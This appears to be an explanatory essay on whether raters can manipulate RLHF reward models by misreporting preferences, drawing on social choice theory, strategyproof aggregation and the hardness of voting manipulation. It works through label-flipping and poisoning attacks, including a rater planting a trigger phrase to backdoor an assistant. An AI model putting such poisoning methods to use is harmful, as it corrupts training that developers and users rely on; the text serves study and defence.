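# Whether manipulating learned preference aggregators is practically feasible

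## Learned preference aggregators and what manipulating one requires

A learned preference aggregator is a model that merges many people's judgements by fitting its parameters to them. The main example is the reward model. Chatbot developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, fit a model that scores any answer in line with those choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people comparing answers, called raters, may be paid annotators or ordinary users who click on the better of two answers.

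Suppose a rater wants a chatbot to favour nuclear power. She compares two answers about energy policy, a careful one that dwells on cost overruns and a sloppy one that recommends building reactors at once. She thinks the careful answer is better overall, but she marks the sloppy one as better because she hopes the label will make the chatbot more supportive of nuclear power. This is manipulation in the technical sense, because she misreports her preference to get a result she wants. If she had preferred the sloppy answer, the same label would have been sincere, and nobody could tell the difference from that label alone.

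*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists data poisoning by individual raters among the method's problems but calls the feasibility of such attacks unclear. The question is hard to answer partly because it combines several others, and partly because theorists developed most of the relevant ideas for elections, which differ from reward models in important ways.

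### One comparison, from label to chatbot

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe, which goes back to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. The developer starts with a language model that can already answer questions, samples two answers to the same prompt, and asks a rater to choose between them. The rater's choice becomes the label. In the nuclear case, the dataset contains the prompt, the careful answer, the sloppy answer, and a record that the sloppy one won. This has the same effect as a label flip, since the texts are unchanged and only the outcome is reversed.

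Next comes the reward model. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt x and an answer y into a single number, r(x, y). To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

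Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Fitting the reward model then means choosing parameters that make the recorded labels as likely as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising this loss, added up over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

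Suppose that, partway through training, the model scores the careful answer two points above the sloppy one. An honest label adds about 0.13 to the loss, while a dishonest, flipped label adds about 2.13. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label moves the scores. Its size is 0.12 for the honest label, which widens the gap, and 0.88 for the flipped label, which narrows it. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore has a stronger effect than one that agrees with them, but other labels counteract it. If a hundred raters judge this same pair, with 88 preferring the careful answer and 12 the sloppy one, and the model is free to fit the pair exactly, the fitted gap is 1.99 points. If one of the 88 lies, the gap falls to 1.90.

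The loss does not identify who supplied a label, and it treats a deliberately false label the same way as an accidental error or a sincere minority opinion. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF methods assume everybody's choices reflect one true reward function, with some noise. When raters disagree, fitting a single model to all of them aggregates their preferences implicitly and rather opaquely.

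The reward model also generalizes beyond the labeled pairs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) writes the score as a weighted sum of features that the language model extracts from the text. A label on one pair changes the weights, and the same weights score every other answer, so a rater can hope to influence more than the pairs she sees. Her labels can also have unintended effects. If the pro-nuclear answers in her batch tend to be short, her labels may raise the scores of short answers more than those of pro-nuclear answers.

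In the last step the developer trains the chatbot, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy, to maximise its average score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The penalty is a coefficient τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

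new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / τ)

The effect of a lie depends on τ, which the rater does not control. In the example, the shift of 0.09 points raises the odds of the sloppy answer against the careful one by about 9% when τ = 1, but multiplies them by about two and a half when τ = 0.1. Actual training may not reach this ideal policy, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size. The formula also includes the starting probability, so an answer the original model would almost never give stays rare unless its score rises a great deal.

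*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that rearranges that last formula to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, so a dishonest label affects the chatbot directly.

All of this depends on human labels reaching the training data. Lambert describes RLHF as now just one part of post-training. In most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods, Lambert notes, a strong language model picks the winner of each pair, so human raters have no labels to falsify.

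### What carries over from voting

A voting rule takes a ranking of the alternatives from each voter and returns one winner. *Strategic Manipulation in Elections* (Singh and de Raaij, 2026), a set of Harvard lecture notes, gives a small example of manipulation under the Borda count. With four alternatives, first place earns three points, second place two, third place one and last place none. Two voters rank b first, then a, c and d. A third voter ranks a first, then b, c and d. Honest ballots give b eight points and a seven, so b wins. The third voter already ranks a first, so she can only help it by ranking b lower. If she reports a, c, d, b instead, then b drops to six points and a wins with seven.

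A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which dates from the 1970s, shows how little room there is for such rules. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state it for rules that always name a single winner, choose among at least three alternatives and accept any ranking a voter might hold. Every such rule has at least one of these defects:

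- it is dictatorial, so that one fixed voter's favourite always wins;
- it shuts out some alternative, which cannot win however people vote;
- it is open to manipulation.

Simple majority is strategyproof when there are only two alternatives. Choosing the median voter's favourite is also strategyproof if the alternatives lie along a line, such as tax rates, and every voter likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction. Gibbard later proved that, if voters may hold any preferences, even a random rule is strategyproof only if it is a lottery over rules in which at most one voter's ballot counts or at most two alternatives can win.

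The theorem guarantees only that, for any other rule, there is some set of ballots at which some voter would gain by lying. It does not establish how often such sets of ballots come up, how much the voter gains, or how she would find the right lie.

How much of this applies to a reward model depends on what counts as an alternative. Conitzer and colleagues consider several candidates, including all possible responses to a prompt and probability distributions over responses. Both give far more than three alternatives, so the theorem's setting is not remote. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) translates RLHF into voting to prove limits on strategyproof training. According to earlier work that Conitzer and colleagues cite, some standard approaches to RLHF also implicitly use the Borda count, the rule that the third voter exploited.

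The differences are just as important. An election has a winner, and changing one ballot usually doesn't change who wins. A reward model is a continuous function over every output the chatbot might produce, so a single label can shift it slightly without deciding any outcome. This makes it easy for a rater to have some effect but hard to have a large one. A rater can also express much less than a voter. The third voter could rank all four alternatives in any order, whereas a rater typically sees pairs that somebody else chose and gives one bit of information about each.

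Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, but this does not protect RLHF, because each comparison affects more than which of those two answers the chatbot gives. The label also trains a model that scores all other answers, so a rater may be willing to mislabel one pair to influence the scores of the others.

### Strategic raters and poisoning attackers

Studies of dishonest labels have two quite different people in mind, and they often describe both as annotators.

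In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, a strategic rater receives a fixed batch of comparisons and controls only the labels on that batch. She has her own reward function and cares about the final policy, so she lies only when lying produces a policy she prefers. She lies by labeling as a person with different preferences would, rather than by labeling honestly and then choosing individual labels to reverse.

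A poisoning attacker wants to change what the model learns, whatever his own preferences. Kusaka and colleagues describe the attacker as an annotator, but assume he can access the whole labelled dataset and flip any label in it, at a cost he tries to minimise. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, also let the attacker choose flips from the entire dataset to reach a policy he has picked in advance. These assumptions are sensible for a worst-case analysis, but they give the attacker more access than an annotator who only labels the tasks assigned to him would have.

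A rater can have far less influence than an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, even if both control the same share of the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on 100,000 comparisons needs 500 particular flips, or 0.5% of the data. A rater who labels 500 randomly assigned comparisons also supplies 0.5% of the data, but on average she will see only two or three of the comparisons the attack needs to flip. A finding that flipping 0.5% of labels is enough is therefore weak evidence that she could manipulate the aggregator, unless the flips in the study were random or came from a single rater's share.

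On the other hand, hitting an exact target is harder than nudging the result in roughly the right direction, which may be all a rater wants. Some raters also control more than labels. Casper and colleagues note that Anthropic's data collection for an early assistant let raters hold open-ended conversations with the model, so a malicious rater could have put a trigger phrase in her prompts and preferred the harmful reply whenever the phrase appeared. Where real raters fall between the two models depends on how the developer collects the data.

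### Five requirements

For the rater in the nuclear example to get what she wants, five things have to hold together.

1. She needs a gain from misreporting: some pattern of dishonest labels has to lead to a chatbot she likes better than the one her honest labels would produce.
2. She needs to be able to compute that pattern, or something close enough to it, in the time she has.
3. She needs the information that goes into the computation, which might include other raters' labels, the rest of the compared outputs and the way the developer trains the model.
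4. She needs influence, meaning that her labels, or those of a coalition she coordinates with, have to weigh enough against everybody else's to make a noticeable difference.
5. Her labels have to survive the checks, such as comparison with other raters' answers or tests of the finished model before release.

Most results address one or two of these and assume the rest. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concerns whether a manipulator can gain by misreporting her preferences. The basic manipulation problem in voting, as Conitzer and Walsh set it out, isolates computation by assuming that the manipulator knows the rule and every other vote. She must then determine whether any ballot she could cast would make a given alternative win.

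The requirements also trade off against each other. A rater who picks the pro-nuclear answer every time needs almost no computation and no inside knowledge, but she probably wastes many of her labels and leaves a pattern that a check could find. A smaller, better-chosen set of lies might escape notice, but she would need to know much more to choose it.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. For example, a shopper might want to spend a gift card to the last cent, choosing from fifty items and taking at most one of each. Checking a basket only requires adding up the prices, but finding the right one is harder because there are more than a quadrillion possible baskets, and every further item doubles the number. No known method is fast for every list of prices. Theorists have proved that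 manipulating certain voting rules is NP-hard, and Yang and colleagues call their own problem NP-hard too. They need a set of label flips whose effects add up to a target, much as the shopper needs prices that add up to the value of the card.

The problem is easy for an actual gift card, however. If the card is worth fifty dollars and prices are in whole cents, there are only about 5,000 totals to track, and a short program can go through the items one by one and mark which totals can be reached. The hard lists are those whose prices have very many digits. NP-hardness describes the worst instances, and Singh and de Raaij likewise warn that a voting rule can be NP-hard to manipulate in general but easy to manipulate in almost every election that comes up in practice.

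## Whether a rater can gain by misreporting

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the incentive to lie with an example that uses ratings instead of comparisons. Three raters score an answer from 0 to 10, and the developer takes the average. Two give it a 6. The third thinks it deserves a 3, and if she says so, the average is 5. If she reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to 3.

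The lie fails if the developer takes the median, the middle of the three ratings, which is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0. A rater whose own rating is below the median cannot lower it by reporting an even lower number. She can only move it by reporting a number above it, and that takes the result further from her view. The median is therefore strategyproof here, provided that all she wants is a result close to her own rating. Exaggeration doesn't work because the median doesn't depend on how far the ratings on either side are from it. For the same reason, a rater who finds an answer slightly poor has the same effect as one who finds it appalling.

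A rater cannot exaggerate in this way in a single comparison, because the label records only which answer won. But she labels many comparisons, and the reward model uses them all to infer how far apart two answers are, so she can exaggerate through the pattern of her labels.

### Why a reward model can behave like a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell's *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) finds that RLHF can implicitly use the Borda count when raters differ in ways hidden from the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite this result as a reason annotators might misreport.

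A short derivation shows where the Borda count comes from. Suppose that raters disagree, that the developer pools their labels without recording who gave them, that every pair of answers comes up equally often, and that the model is free to give each answer any score. Write p(a, c) for the share of labels that favour answer a over answer c. When the Bradley-Terry loss is at its minimum, its slope with respect to every score is zero, which for each answer a means:

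sum over c of p(a, c) = sum over c of σ(r(a) − r(c))

If each rater has a complete ranking and labels according to it, the left side is a's Borda score divided by the number of raters, because a earns a point from each rater for every answer that rater ranks below it. Counting an answer's comparison with itself as a tie adds one half to both sides and makes the right side the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer a. An answer with a higher Borda score therefore always gets a higher reward.

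We can rerun the four-way election from the previous section with labels. Two raters rank the answers b, a, c, d and a third ranks them a, b, c, d, and each labels all six pairs. With honest labels, the fitted reward for b is 0.69 points higher than for a. Now the third rater reverses her labels on two comparisons she hardly cares about, claiming to prefer both c and d to b. After refitting, the reward for a, her favorite, is about 0.44 points higher than for b, although two of the three raters still label b as better than a.

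Real training meets the conditions only roughly. Shared features tie the scores together, so the model can't set each one freely, and developers don't compare all pairs equally often. The hidden disagreement is essential, though. If all raters shared one reward function and differed only by Bradley-Terry noise, ranking by Borda count would give the same order as the shared reward, and raters would have no errors in the ranking to correct by misreporting.

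### Exaggeration under linear rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues study incentives in RLHF directly, with a simpler model of reward. Every answer has a list of known features, and a rater's reward is a weighted sum of them. Raters differ only in their weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across raters.

Two published methods are designed to account for disagreement among raters instead of pooling all the labels. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises the raters' total estimated reward, with an allowance for estimation error. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the reward of the worst-off rater. Neither is strategyproof, even with enough labels to estimate every rater's weights exactly.

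For Pessimistic Social Welfare, the proof uses two raters, two features and two answers. Answer X scores ½ on both features, while answer Y scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. The first rater cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and the second rater cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). The first rater pretends to dislike the second feature by reporting (1, −1).

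| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| First rater, honest | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second rater | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total with honest reports | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| First rater, lying | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the lie | 0.50 | **0.75** |

The lie changes the winner from X to Y and raises the first rater's true reward from 0.50 to 0.75. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if the second rater has weights (½, ½). With honest reports, the worse-off rater gets 0.50 from X and 0.375 from Y, so the method picks X. If the first rater claims to get no reward from X, a method that must choose a single answer picks Y.

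Kleine Buening and colleagues then ask how much one lying rater can harm the others under Pessimistic Social Welfare. Their construction, with example numbers filled in, has eleven raters and three features. Ten raters each put a weight of 0.1 on the first feature and care about nothing else. The eleventh puts a weight of 1 on the second feature, and nobody cares about the third. Answer X has 0.99 of the first feature and none of the others, while answer Y has 0.1 of the second and 0.995 of the third. If everyone reports honestly, X totals 0.99 and Y totals 0.1, so X wins and the eleventh rater gets nothing.

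She then claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1. This raises Y's reported total to 0.995, just enough to beat X. Her true reward rises from 0 to 0.1, while the other ten lose a total of 0.99. Shrinking Y's share of the second feature towards zero can make the remaining true welfare arbitrarily small. In this sense, a single rater can do almost unlimited damage.

The example relies on the other ten raters having weak preferences. Her report has a weight of 1, the most the model allows, and theirs add up to exactly 1. If each of them had cared at full strength, X's total would have been 9.9 and her lie would have changed nothing. The liar also gains less when her lie leaves less welfare, so she has the least reason to tell the most destructive version of it.

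*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, in which raters report probabilities instead of choosing a winner. One rater thinks the split between two answers should be 60% to 40%, and all the others think it should be 20% to 80%. The aggregation rule takes the lowest figure reported for each answer, here 20% and 40%, and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives 33% to 67%. If the first rater instead reports about 87% to 13%, the lowest figures become 20% and about 13%, which rescale to exactly the 60% to 40% split she wanted.

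This works against any number of other raters, because a single person sets the lowest figure. Under averaging with ten raters, her lie would have raised the first answer's share only from 24% to about 27%. How much a lone rater can gain therefore depends heavily on the aggregation rule. Rules designed to protect dissenters, such as Park and colleagues' minimum or MaxMin-RLHF, can give one extreme report a great deal of influence.

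### Removing the incentive and what it costs

Park and colleagues propose charging raters, through taxes or reduced payments, for the harm their reports do to others. They design the charges so that reporting honestly is always a rater's best strategy. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payment schemes often impractical and look for a training method that removes the incentive to lie without them.

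They first prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, however many labels it has. The proof shows that a strategyproof training method would yield a strategyproof voting rule, which must have one of the defects listed in the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. If the defect is dictatorship, the rule picks the dictator's favourite answer, even if that answer is worthless to everyone else and her second choice is nearly as good for her and excellent for them.

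Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this limit by adding an assumption and requiring only approximate strategyproofness. It fits a separate set of weights to each rater's labels by maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) and draws a confidence region around each set. It then takes the median weight on each feature across raters, for every combination of weights within those regions, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance over the resulting medians.

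The assumption is that the policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the median is negative. Like the rater who wanted a 3, a rater who wants more of a feature whose median weight is negative can't move the median her way by exaggerating. In the example with eleven raters, the median weight on the third feature stays at zero whatever the liar claims. If the method estimated every rater's weights exactly, it would be fully strategyproof.

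Estimation errors restore some incentive to misreport, because they can change the sign of a median. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a rater can gain at most a constant times κ√(d/n), up to logarithmic terms, so quadrupling n, the number of labels per rater, roughly halves the bound. Here d is the number of features, and κ is smaller when the rater's comparisons better cover the policies that might result.

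The method's drawback is that it lowers the quality of the policy. The upper bound on the loss of average reward has one term that shrinks like √(d/k) as the number of raters k grows, and another that grows like k√(d/n), where n is the number of labels from each rater. To hold the second term steady while doubling the number of raters, the developer would need four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total. The actual loss may be smaller than this bound.

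The first part also assumes that the median weight is close to the average weight when there are many raters, which may not be true when opinions are skewed. If 40% of raters want a feature with weight 1 and the other 60% mildly oppose it with weight −0.1, the average is 0.34 but the median is −0.1. The method then discourages the feature, against the interests of the group as a whole, however many raters take part.

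The independence assumption may be the bigger obstacle for chatbots, because a developer usually can't make answers more thorough without also making them longer. When features change together, a rater may again have reason to misreport her weight on one to influence another, as the first rater did in the table.

### When honest labels are the rater's best choice

In all of these examples, raters can misstate how strongly they feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) finds that ordinary RLHF, which pools all raters' labels, becomes strategyproof if raters can only say which of two answers they prefer and always give the same label to the same pair.

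Their model also has linear rewards, but it represents a chatbot by its Bradley-Terry probabilities of choosing between two options. They assume that the mix of pairs is the same in training and in use. Under that assumption, each feature has the same average value in the fitted model's choices as in the options the raters labeled as better. Anyone whose reward is linear in those features is therefore as well off, on average, with the trained model as with one that answers each query by picking a rater at random and choosing as she would.

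Under that procedure, a false label can only hurt the rater who gives it. If she is selected and has labeled the answer she considers worse as the better one, she gets that worse answer. Her label on one pair doesn't affect the outcome on any other, so she does best by labeling every pair honestly. Wojtowicz and colleagues call such a rule "voting by issues" because the group in effect settles each query by a separate vote.

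The Bradley-Terry model treats a rater's choices as noisy. A rater who prefers one answer by one point picks it 73% of the time, and one who prefers it by three points picks it 95% of the time, so how often she picks an answer shows how strongly she prefers it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater always gains by labeling as if her preferences were stronger than they are. No exaggeration is optimal, because a larger one would do slightly better.

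This manipulation is mild, however. The more she exaggerates, the closer her labels come to picking the answer she truly prefers every time. If the 27% of choices that went the other way were slips of attention, eliminating them is just careful work. Kleine Buening and colleagues chose their definition of a lie partly to separate manipulation from this sort of noise correction. Perfect consistency misrepresents her preference only if her hesitation is part of it.

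Wojtowicz and colleagues also bound how far honest but noisy labels move RLHF away from the strategyproof rule. The bound falls exponentially with the smallest reward gap that a rater perceives on any pair. If that gap is three points, the exponential factor is about 0.05, but if the rater is nearly indifferent on even one pair, the bound is almost useless.

The result is also subject to the trade-off between honesty and welfare. When a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, picking raters at random can yield an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preferences to human choices in four areas, including kidney allocation and language model responses, and found only a limited loss of welfare, which was smaller where people agreed more.

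### How far the linear model carries

The theorem seems to rule out the nuclear rater's plan to mark the worse answer as better, but that depends on how closely a real chatbot fits the model.

The linearity assumption still allows for complex models, because the features can be complicated functions of the text. Wojtowicz and colleagues state that their guarantees hold exactly when developers keep the features fixed and train only a linear layer on top. If training also changes the features, or the features leave out something people care about, the guarantees hold only for the approximation. A rater who cares about something the features miss can't count on the fitted model to match her labels in that respect.

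The mix of pairs matters even if rewards are linear. Suppose the nuclear rater values a unit of quality at 1 and a unit of support for nuclear power at 0.5. The careful answer is one unit better and one unit less supportive, so she prefers it by 0.5. If training pairs match those in use, her honest label helps her in proportion to that 0.5. Now suppose training pairs vary equally and independently in quality and support, but answers in use differ so little in quality that changing the model's weight on quality matters only a tenth as much as changing its weight on support. While the model's scores are still small, the effect of her honest label on her welfare is then proportional to 0.1 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.4, so she does better by marking the sloppy answer.

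The theorem also assumes that the chatbot chooses between two given answers, whereas RLHF trains it to favour whatever scores highest among everything it might write. Suppose the third rater in the Borda example values the answers a, b, c and d at 10, 8, 1 and 0. If the chatbot only ever chose between two of them, with all six pairs equally likely, her lie would lower her average value from about 7.6 to 6.8, in line with the theorem. If it always gave the top-scoring answer, the lie would raise her value from 8 to 10.

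Actual training falls between these cases, depending on τ, the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting point. If the original model gives all four answers equally often and training reaches the ideal policy, the lie lowers the rater's value from about 8.7 to 7.8 when τ = 1, but raises it from 8.0 to almost 10 when τ = 0.1. The rater therefore needs to know roughly how hard the developer will optimise before she can tell whether lying would help her.

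The two sets of results are compatible. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pairwise labelling does not necessarily reward dishonesty by itself. The incentive to misreport comes from how the developer combines the labels, which pairs the raters see, and how strongly training favours the highest score.

### Whether the gain is worth the trouble

The cases above in which a rater gains by lying have few raters and convenient numbers. The rater who reported 0 instead of 3 moved an average of three ratings by a full point. With a thousand ratings, the same lie would move the average by 0.003.

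The result on noisy labels gives a similar figure for reward models, because a rater's gain is proportional to her share of the labels. Suppose she supplies one in every thousand labels for each kind of pair and always prefers one answer by one point. If she labels that answer as better every time, instead of giving honest but noisy labels, she gains at most about 0.00027 points per query. That is too little for her to notice if she cares only about her own conversations with the chatbot.

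She might still think it worthwhile if she cares about what other people read. Over 100 million queries on the subject, the same shift adds up to about 27,000 points, as much as changing the answer in 27,000 conversations. An activist or a company promoting a product is therefore a more plausible manipulator than someone who only wants better answers for herself. A false label also takes no more effort than an honest one, so even a small gain might be enough if the rater already knows which labels to falsify.

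A paid annotator has more reason to work fast, or to guess which answer her employer wants, than to steer the model. She wants to be paid and keep her job, but she has no stake in most of the subjects she is assigned and may never use the finished chatbot. Rushing and guessing both produce labels that differ from her real preferences, but neither is an attempt to change what the chatbot says. Theoretical work on manipulation assumes that raters have a motive to misreport. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that annotators might do so to reinforce narratives they favour, and Park and colleagues point to online rating systems, where users may give extreme scores to pull the total towards their own view. But those users chose what to rate, often because they felt strongly about it, whereas a paid annotator rates the pairs the developer assigns.

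## Voting rules for which finding a manipulation is computationally hard

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards a misreport, but an activist with a good reason to lie still has to work out which lie to tell. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed using this difficulty as a defence. If finding a successful lie takes too long, a rule that is manipulable in principle may be safe in practice. They wanted rules that make it quick to count the votes but slow to find a successful manipulation, and they compared this to cryptography, where the intended reader should be able to decode a message easily and everyone else should find it difficult.

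### The manipulator's problem

Bartholdi and colleagues framed manipulation as the yes-or-no question of whether a voter who knows the rule and every other ballot can cast a ballot that makes a particular candidate p win. To find the best result she can get, she can ask this about each candidate in order of preference.

A method for finding a manipulation counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of candidates and voters. Trying every ballot is not fast in this sense, because the number of possible rankings grows faster than any fixed power of the number of candidates.

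### A greedy method for one voter

When critics told Jean-Charles de Borda that his rule was easy to manipulate, he replied, according to Singh and de Raaij, that he intended it for honest men. The critics were right. Suppose that four people have voted as follows:

- a > p > b > c
- b > a > p > c
- c > b > p > a
- a > p > c > b

Under the Borda count, a has 8 points, p and b have 6 each, and c has 4. A fifth voter's honest ranking is p > a > b > c, which would make a the winner over p by 10 points to 9.

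She can do better with a greedy method, which fills in her ballot from the top and never revises a choice. She puts p first, bringing p to 9 points. For each later place, she looks for any remaining candidate who would still have fewer points than p. Second place would bring a to 10 points but c only to 6, so she puts c second. Third place would bring a to 9, tying p, but b only to 7, so she puts b third and a last.

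| | a | p | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four ballots | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| With the honest ballot p > a > b > c | **10** | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| With the greedy ballot p > c > b > a | 8 | **9** | 7 | 6 |

Of the 24 possible ballots, only this one and p > b > c > a make p the sole winner. The method finds one of them without searching through the rest.

If the method gets stuck because no remaining candidate fits in the next place, then no ballot can make p win. Suppose a winning ballot did exist, and let u be the unplaced candidate it ranks highest. That ballot ranks all the other unplaced candidates below u, so putting u in the next free place gives her no more points than she had on the winning ballot. Candidate p, now in first place, has at least as many points as before. Since u lost to p on the winning ballot, she still loses to p in the next free place. So u fits there, which contradicts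 the assumption that the method was stuck.

This argument works for the Borda count and for any other rule that elects the candidate with the highest score, provided that a candidate's score never falls when a voter moves more candidates below her. Bartholdi and colleagues list several such rules, including plurality, which counts first places; Copeland's rule, which counts each candidate's head-to-head wins minus her losses; and maximin, which judges each candidate by her worst head-to-head result. Adding these scores together doesn't make manipulation harder, even with weights such as a third for Borda, a fifth for Copeland and two sevenths for maximin. With 100 candidates, the greedy method needs at most 10,000 checks.

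The result on Borda matters most for reward models, because pooled comparisons can rank answers as a Borda count would. The rater in the previous section who claimed to prefer both c and d to b submitted the ballot that the greedy method would have given her.

### Rules that are hard for a single voter

Bartholdi and colleagues found their first hard rule, second-order Copeland, in chess, where federations use variants of it to break ties in tournaments. Among the tied players, the winner is the one whose defeated opponents have the highest total Copeland score. In an election, a voter can therefore help a candidate by reordering two others at the bottom of her ballot, because the candidate may have beaten one of them. The greedy method fails because she can't tell whether a candidate can go in second place until she knows the rest of the ballot.

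The proof that no other fast method is likely to exist uses a reduction, which turns any instance of a problem already known to be hard into an election that can be manipulated exactly when that instance has a solution. A fast method for finding manipulations would therefore also solve the hard problem quickly.

In their election, p and several rivals are level on the first-order score, and each rival is three points behind p on the second. Some pairs of minor candidates are tied with each other, and the manipulator's ballot can break each tie either way. Each rival has beaten three minor candidates, each from a different pair. If all three win their tied contests, the rival gains three points and catches p. The manipulator therefore has to break the ties so that, for every rival, at least one of the three loses. Each tie she breaks affects several rivals, and with 50 pairs there are about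 a quadrillion combinations. This is a form of satisfiability, the standard NP-hard problem of choosing a true or false value for each variable so that every clause in a list contains at least one true statement.

The single transferable vote (STV) is much more common in elections. Each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots on to their next choice, until someone has a majority. Australia's House of Representatives and the Academy Awards both use it (Walsh, 2010, *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*). Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that finding a manipulation under STV is NP-hard for a single voter, and argued that STV was apparently the only voting rule in use that resisted manipulation in this way.

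Under STV, even the first step of the greedy method, ranking the preferred candidate first, can be a mistake. Suppose that thirteen people have voted: five rank p first, four vote q > p > r, and four vote r > q > p. If q and r tie for last place, r is eliminated. If a fourteenth voter who wants p to win ranks p first, p has six first places and q and r have four each. Then r is eliminated, r's ballots pass to q, and q beats p by 8 to 6. If she votes r > p > q instead, q is eliminated first, q's ballots pass to p, and p beats r by 9 to 5. She can get p elected only by ranking someone else first. With more candidates there are more rounds, and each elimination can change who is eliminated next.

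Conitzer and Walsh also list ranked pairs, which researchers proved in 2009 to be computationally hard for one voter to manipulate. This rule goes through the head-to-head victories from the largest margin to the smallest, accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted, and elects the candidate at the top of the resulting order.

Designers can also modify a rule to make finding a manipulation computationally hard. For example, Conitzer and Walsh describe adding a first round in which candidates face each other in pairs and only the winners go on to the main count. Small details such as tie-breaking can have the same effect. Finding a manipulation under Borda is easy for one voter if the rule breaks ties by picking one of the tied candidates at random, but NP-hard if it picks a random ballot and elects whichever tied candidate that ballot ranks highest.

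### Coalitions under the Borda count

The greedy method solves the Borda problem for one voter, but two voters working together face a harder problem. Suppose that x has 3 points, y has 4, z has 5 and d has none. Two voters want d to win, and ties go in their favour. If both rank d first, d finishes with 6 points, so x can take at most 3 more points, y at most 2 and z at most 1. Their two ballots must give exactly 6 points to these three candidates, so each candidate must receive the most it can take.

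If the first voter uses the greedy method on her own, she votes d > x > y > z, which brings x, y and z to 5 points each. The second voter then has to put one of them second, which raises that candidate to 7 points, and d loses. They succeed only if they plan together, for example by voting d > y > x > z and d > x > z > y. Every candidate then has 6 points, and d wins the tie.

Planning a coalition's ballots under the Borda rule is NP-hard when there are many candidates. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) and *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard* (Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger, 2011) proved this independently. Both proofs start from a puzzle in which you write the numbers from 1 to n in each of two rows, in any order, so that each column adds up to a given target. Each row becomes a ballot and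 each column a candidate, and the target determines how many points that candidate can receive without beating the coalition's favourite. The puzzle is hard even though its numbers are small, so keeping track of every reachable total, which solved the gift card problem, doesn't help here. Betzler and colleagues also show that the manipulation problem remains hard when only three other people vote.

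These proofs assume that every coalition member submits a ranking, but raters label pairs, and their labels don't have to be consistent with any ranking. Suppose the manipulation succeeds only if the rivals x, y and z each gain at most one more point. Any ranking of the three gives one of them two points, but a rater can label x better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, which gives each exactly one. If every coalition member labels every pair, the coalition only needs to distribute the wins so that no rival gets too many, which standard network flow algorithms can do quickly. The hardness of manipulating Borda with two voters therefore doesn't protect a reward model trained on pooled comparisons, even when it ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would.

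### Few candidates and weighted votes

When there are few candidates and votes can be counted quickly, it is easy to find a manipulation for a single voter, if one exists. With five candidates there are 120 possible ballots, so a computer can try each one and see who wins. With ten candidates there are about 3.6 million ballots, which is still manageable, but with twenty there are more than two quintillion.

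A manipulator often does not need to try every ballot, even under a rule that is computationally hard to manipulate. *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* (Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, 2007) gives a method for finding a manipulation by a single voter under STV. The method's running time grows, at worst, in proportion to 1.62 to the power of the number of candidates, a factor of only about 15,500 for twenty candidates.

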